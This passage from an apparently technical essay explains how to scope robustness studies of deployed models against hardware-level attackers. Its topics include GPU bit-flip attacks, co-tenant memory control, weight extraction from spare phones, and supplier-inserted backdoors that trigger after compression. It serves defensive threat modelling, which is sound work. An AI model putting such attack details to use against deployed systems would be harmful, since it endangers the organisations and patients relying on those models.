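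A robustness study should cover an attack only if the attacker's access doesn't already offer an easier way to reach the same goal. The author should write down the easiest route, taking into account money, time, skill and the risk of getting caught. Whether the attack is still worth studying depends on the goal. An attacker who can edit the model's replies doesn't need a backdoor to deceive the clinic, but might want one in a weights file that the clinic will share with other hospitals.

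**An attack belongs in the robustness study only if the people who develop or deploy the model can do something about it.** They can choose a number format, hash the weights, test the compressed version or stop relying on secret weights, but they can't repair a GPU's page tables. If only the chip maker can fix the problem, the attack should go in the security review, and the robustness study should include the explicit assumption that somebody has dealt with it.

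The third condition also involves cost. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by a percentage points when there is no attack and raises it by b points during one. It improves average accuracy only if attacks are under way for more than a share

a / (a + b)

of the time. A defence that costs 0.5 points and saves 60 breaks even at about 0.8%, or three days of attack a year. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended image classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A hash of the weights costs no accuracy, so it can be worthwhile even against a rare attack. The calculation treats all errors as equal, which they aren't when one of them is a missed tumour.

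The result of this test can change over time. As far as anyone knew in August 2025, a weight attack on a shared A6000 met the second condition, but now it usually doesn't. Authors should therefore date their answer and recheck it when somebody publishes a new attack or fix.

### Three cases

The table fills in the six-part statement for three attackers, along with each one's position and the platform conditions. The budgets are invented.

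| | Language model on shared workstation cards | Face recognition in a stolen phone | Model on a single-tenant cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Co-tenant | Holder of the device | Supplier of the model or compiler |
| Operation | Corrupt bits in GPU memory; may lead to control of everything | Show the camera any face; record emissions; disturb calculations | Replace one component |
| Precision | Limited to weak cells | Hits the right moment in some attempts | Exact |
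| Budget | One week on one card | Months and several spare phones, but five tries before the phone asks for a passcode | One software release |
| Persistence | Until the weights reload | One try | Until the owner replaces the component |
| Timing | After loading | Any time after the theft | Before deployment only |
| Knowledge | Public base model and software versions, but not the fine-tuned weights | Design of the model, perhaps its weights from a spare phone | Everything about the component; the owner's usual tests |
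| Platform | GDDR6 memory, ECC off | Locked phone | HBM memory, ECC on, no other customers |

**The language model on shared cards.** Ranked by how much the owner should worry, the attacks are:

1. Taking control of GPU memory, which lets the attacker read the weights and prompts and change any answer.
2. Ruining the model with a flip in a leading exponent bit.
3. Causing chosen wrong answers. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all the weights, which this one doesn't at first, and the attack needs several exact bits.

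If the provider turns ECC on, crashing the GPU ranks first and changing weights directly ranks last. With ECC off, neither weight attack meets the second condition. The owner should pay for ECC or a whole card before paying for a study of flipped weights. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered these cards with ECC off by default, so the owner has to ask whether it is on.

A claim that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests holds for users who can only send prompts, but not for the co-tenant, who could take control and edit the weights. Claims that depend on a secret in GPU memory also fail against the co-tenant. *ObfusBFA* (2025) proposes a defence that transforms the model and its code using random numbers. The paper specifies what its attacker knows unusually completely: the original weights, the training data, the libraries and the compiler settings. But it assumes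 that the attacker can't see the transformed model, which someone with control of GPU memory could read.

If the provider separates page tables from users' data but leaves ECC off, weight flips pass the test again. The study should then flip random bits in the deployed model, including its biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* explains that in models that compute only with integers, one flipped high-order bit in a bias can push a whole channel to its limit for every input. An attacker who will accept any of many such bits doesn't need one particular bit to be stored in a weak memory cell.

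**The phone.** Gilmer and colleagues use a stolen phone as an example of an attack without limits on the input. The thief has no reason to make only small changes to a picture and can hold up any object at all. The attacks are roughly in this order:

1. Showing the camera a mask. Earlier demonstrations had fooled the iPhone's face recognition.
2. Extracting weights from a spare phone to design a better mask.
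3. Disturbing the final comparison so that the phone accepts a face it should reject, much like the attack on smartcard PINs.
4. Disturbing the network so that it produces the wrong result.

The fourth attack is usually redundant, since the third reaches the same goal through one comparison instead of thousands of calculations. The designers of the phone's processor and unlocking software are responsible for preventing the third. Limiting the number of tries helps against both. If a fault has a one in ten chance of working on each try, the thief has a 41% chance of success with five tries and a 27% chance with three.

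Weight extraction meets all three conditions. The thief can buy a spare phone, having the spare's weights doesn't unlock the stolen phone, and the developers can respond by giving their testers the weights. A proof that tiny pixel changes don't matter remains true but has little bearing on this thief. Measuring how often the phone accepts masks is much more useful if the people who made the masks knew the weights. Even that measurement depends on the phone computing normally.

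In the single-tenant cluster, attacker-induced bit flips are the least likely threat, because nobody else rents the servers and no one has demonstrated Rowhammer on their memory. The most likely threat is an ordinary break-in, for instance through a malicious package such as torchtriton. A break-in can give the attacker full control of the cluster, so it fails the second condition and is the security team's responsibility.

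Suppliers and employees fall between these two. A supplier might provide a model that misbehaves only after compression, or a compiler that adds a backdoor. These threats pass the test because the supplier has no later access and the owner can check the compressed version or choose another source. An employee who can only upload weights is also a threat that passes, and the owner can require a second person to approve the file's hash.

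Claims about robustness to manipulated inputs are the most likely to remain valid when an attacker can reach the computing platform, as long as the owner can show that the tested version is the one running. Ordinary test data can't support a claim that the model contains no backdoor. The owner should also test for accidental corruption, which is more likely than a deliberate bit flip on a large cluster, and report the results under reliability.

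### What a paper should report

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is a good example. It studies models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The attacker knows the weights and can flip up to a stated number of bits, but can't change the training, the inputs or the robot's surroundings. The paper says it simulates the flips and that the machine has no effective ECC. To test a defence that protects selected weights, it repeats the search among the unprotected ones.

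It also states the limits of its evidence. One type of model collapsed after one to five flips, a number comparable to what earlier hardware attacks had achieved. The other type needed about 100 to 300, and the paper does not claim that anyone could deliver that many. Even the comparison for small numbers needs care because, as the paper notes, reaching particular bits depends on the device and on where the data sits in memory. *GPUHammer* produced eight flips, wherever the memory was weak. With 4 KB pages, the chance that the whole card could supply five exact bits at that rate would be about one in four billion.

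A robustness paper should report at least the following.

- **Assumed integrity.** Which of the weights, code and outputs does the study assume are unaltered, and for how long? "The weights match their hash at loading" is a weaker assumption than "the weights never change".
- **The version tested.** This means the compressed and compiled model on a named processor, with ECC and the IOMMU recorded as on or off.
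- **Real, inferred or simulated faults.** *GPUThor* shows why the middle category matters. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 places across four types of card where two bits flipped in the same 16-byte block, and two places where three did. They could infer what ECC would have done with these, but they could turn it on and check on only one type.
- **The cheapest attack and its cost.** Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. Counting queries isn't a substitute. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the team in third place used 608 and submitted first.
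- **Results for weaker attackers too.** Gilmer and colleagues warn about defences that seem to do better against a stronger attacker, because the stronger one could always imitate the weaker. *DeepDyve* fits this pattern, since it noticed more of the errors from chosen flips than from random ones. An attacker who can choose flips could pick the kind that the random test showed it misses, so even the lower figure is too optimistic as a worst case.
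- **What the claim excludes.** The paper should name the excluded attackers and say who has to deal with them.

For the clinic, a claim that follows this list might read: "The 4-bit model, compiled for an A6000 with ECC on, kept 62% accuracy when testers who knew the weights changed each pixel by at most 3%. We assume the weights and program did not change after loading. We did not test hardware faults, and the result does not cover attacks by other users of the card, the cloud operator or the compiler's supplier."
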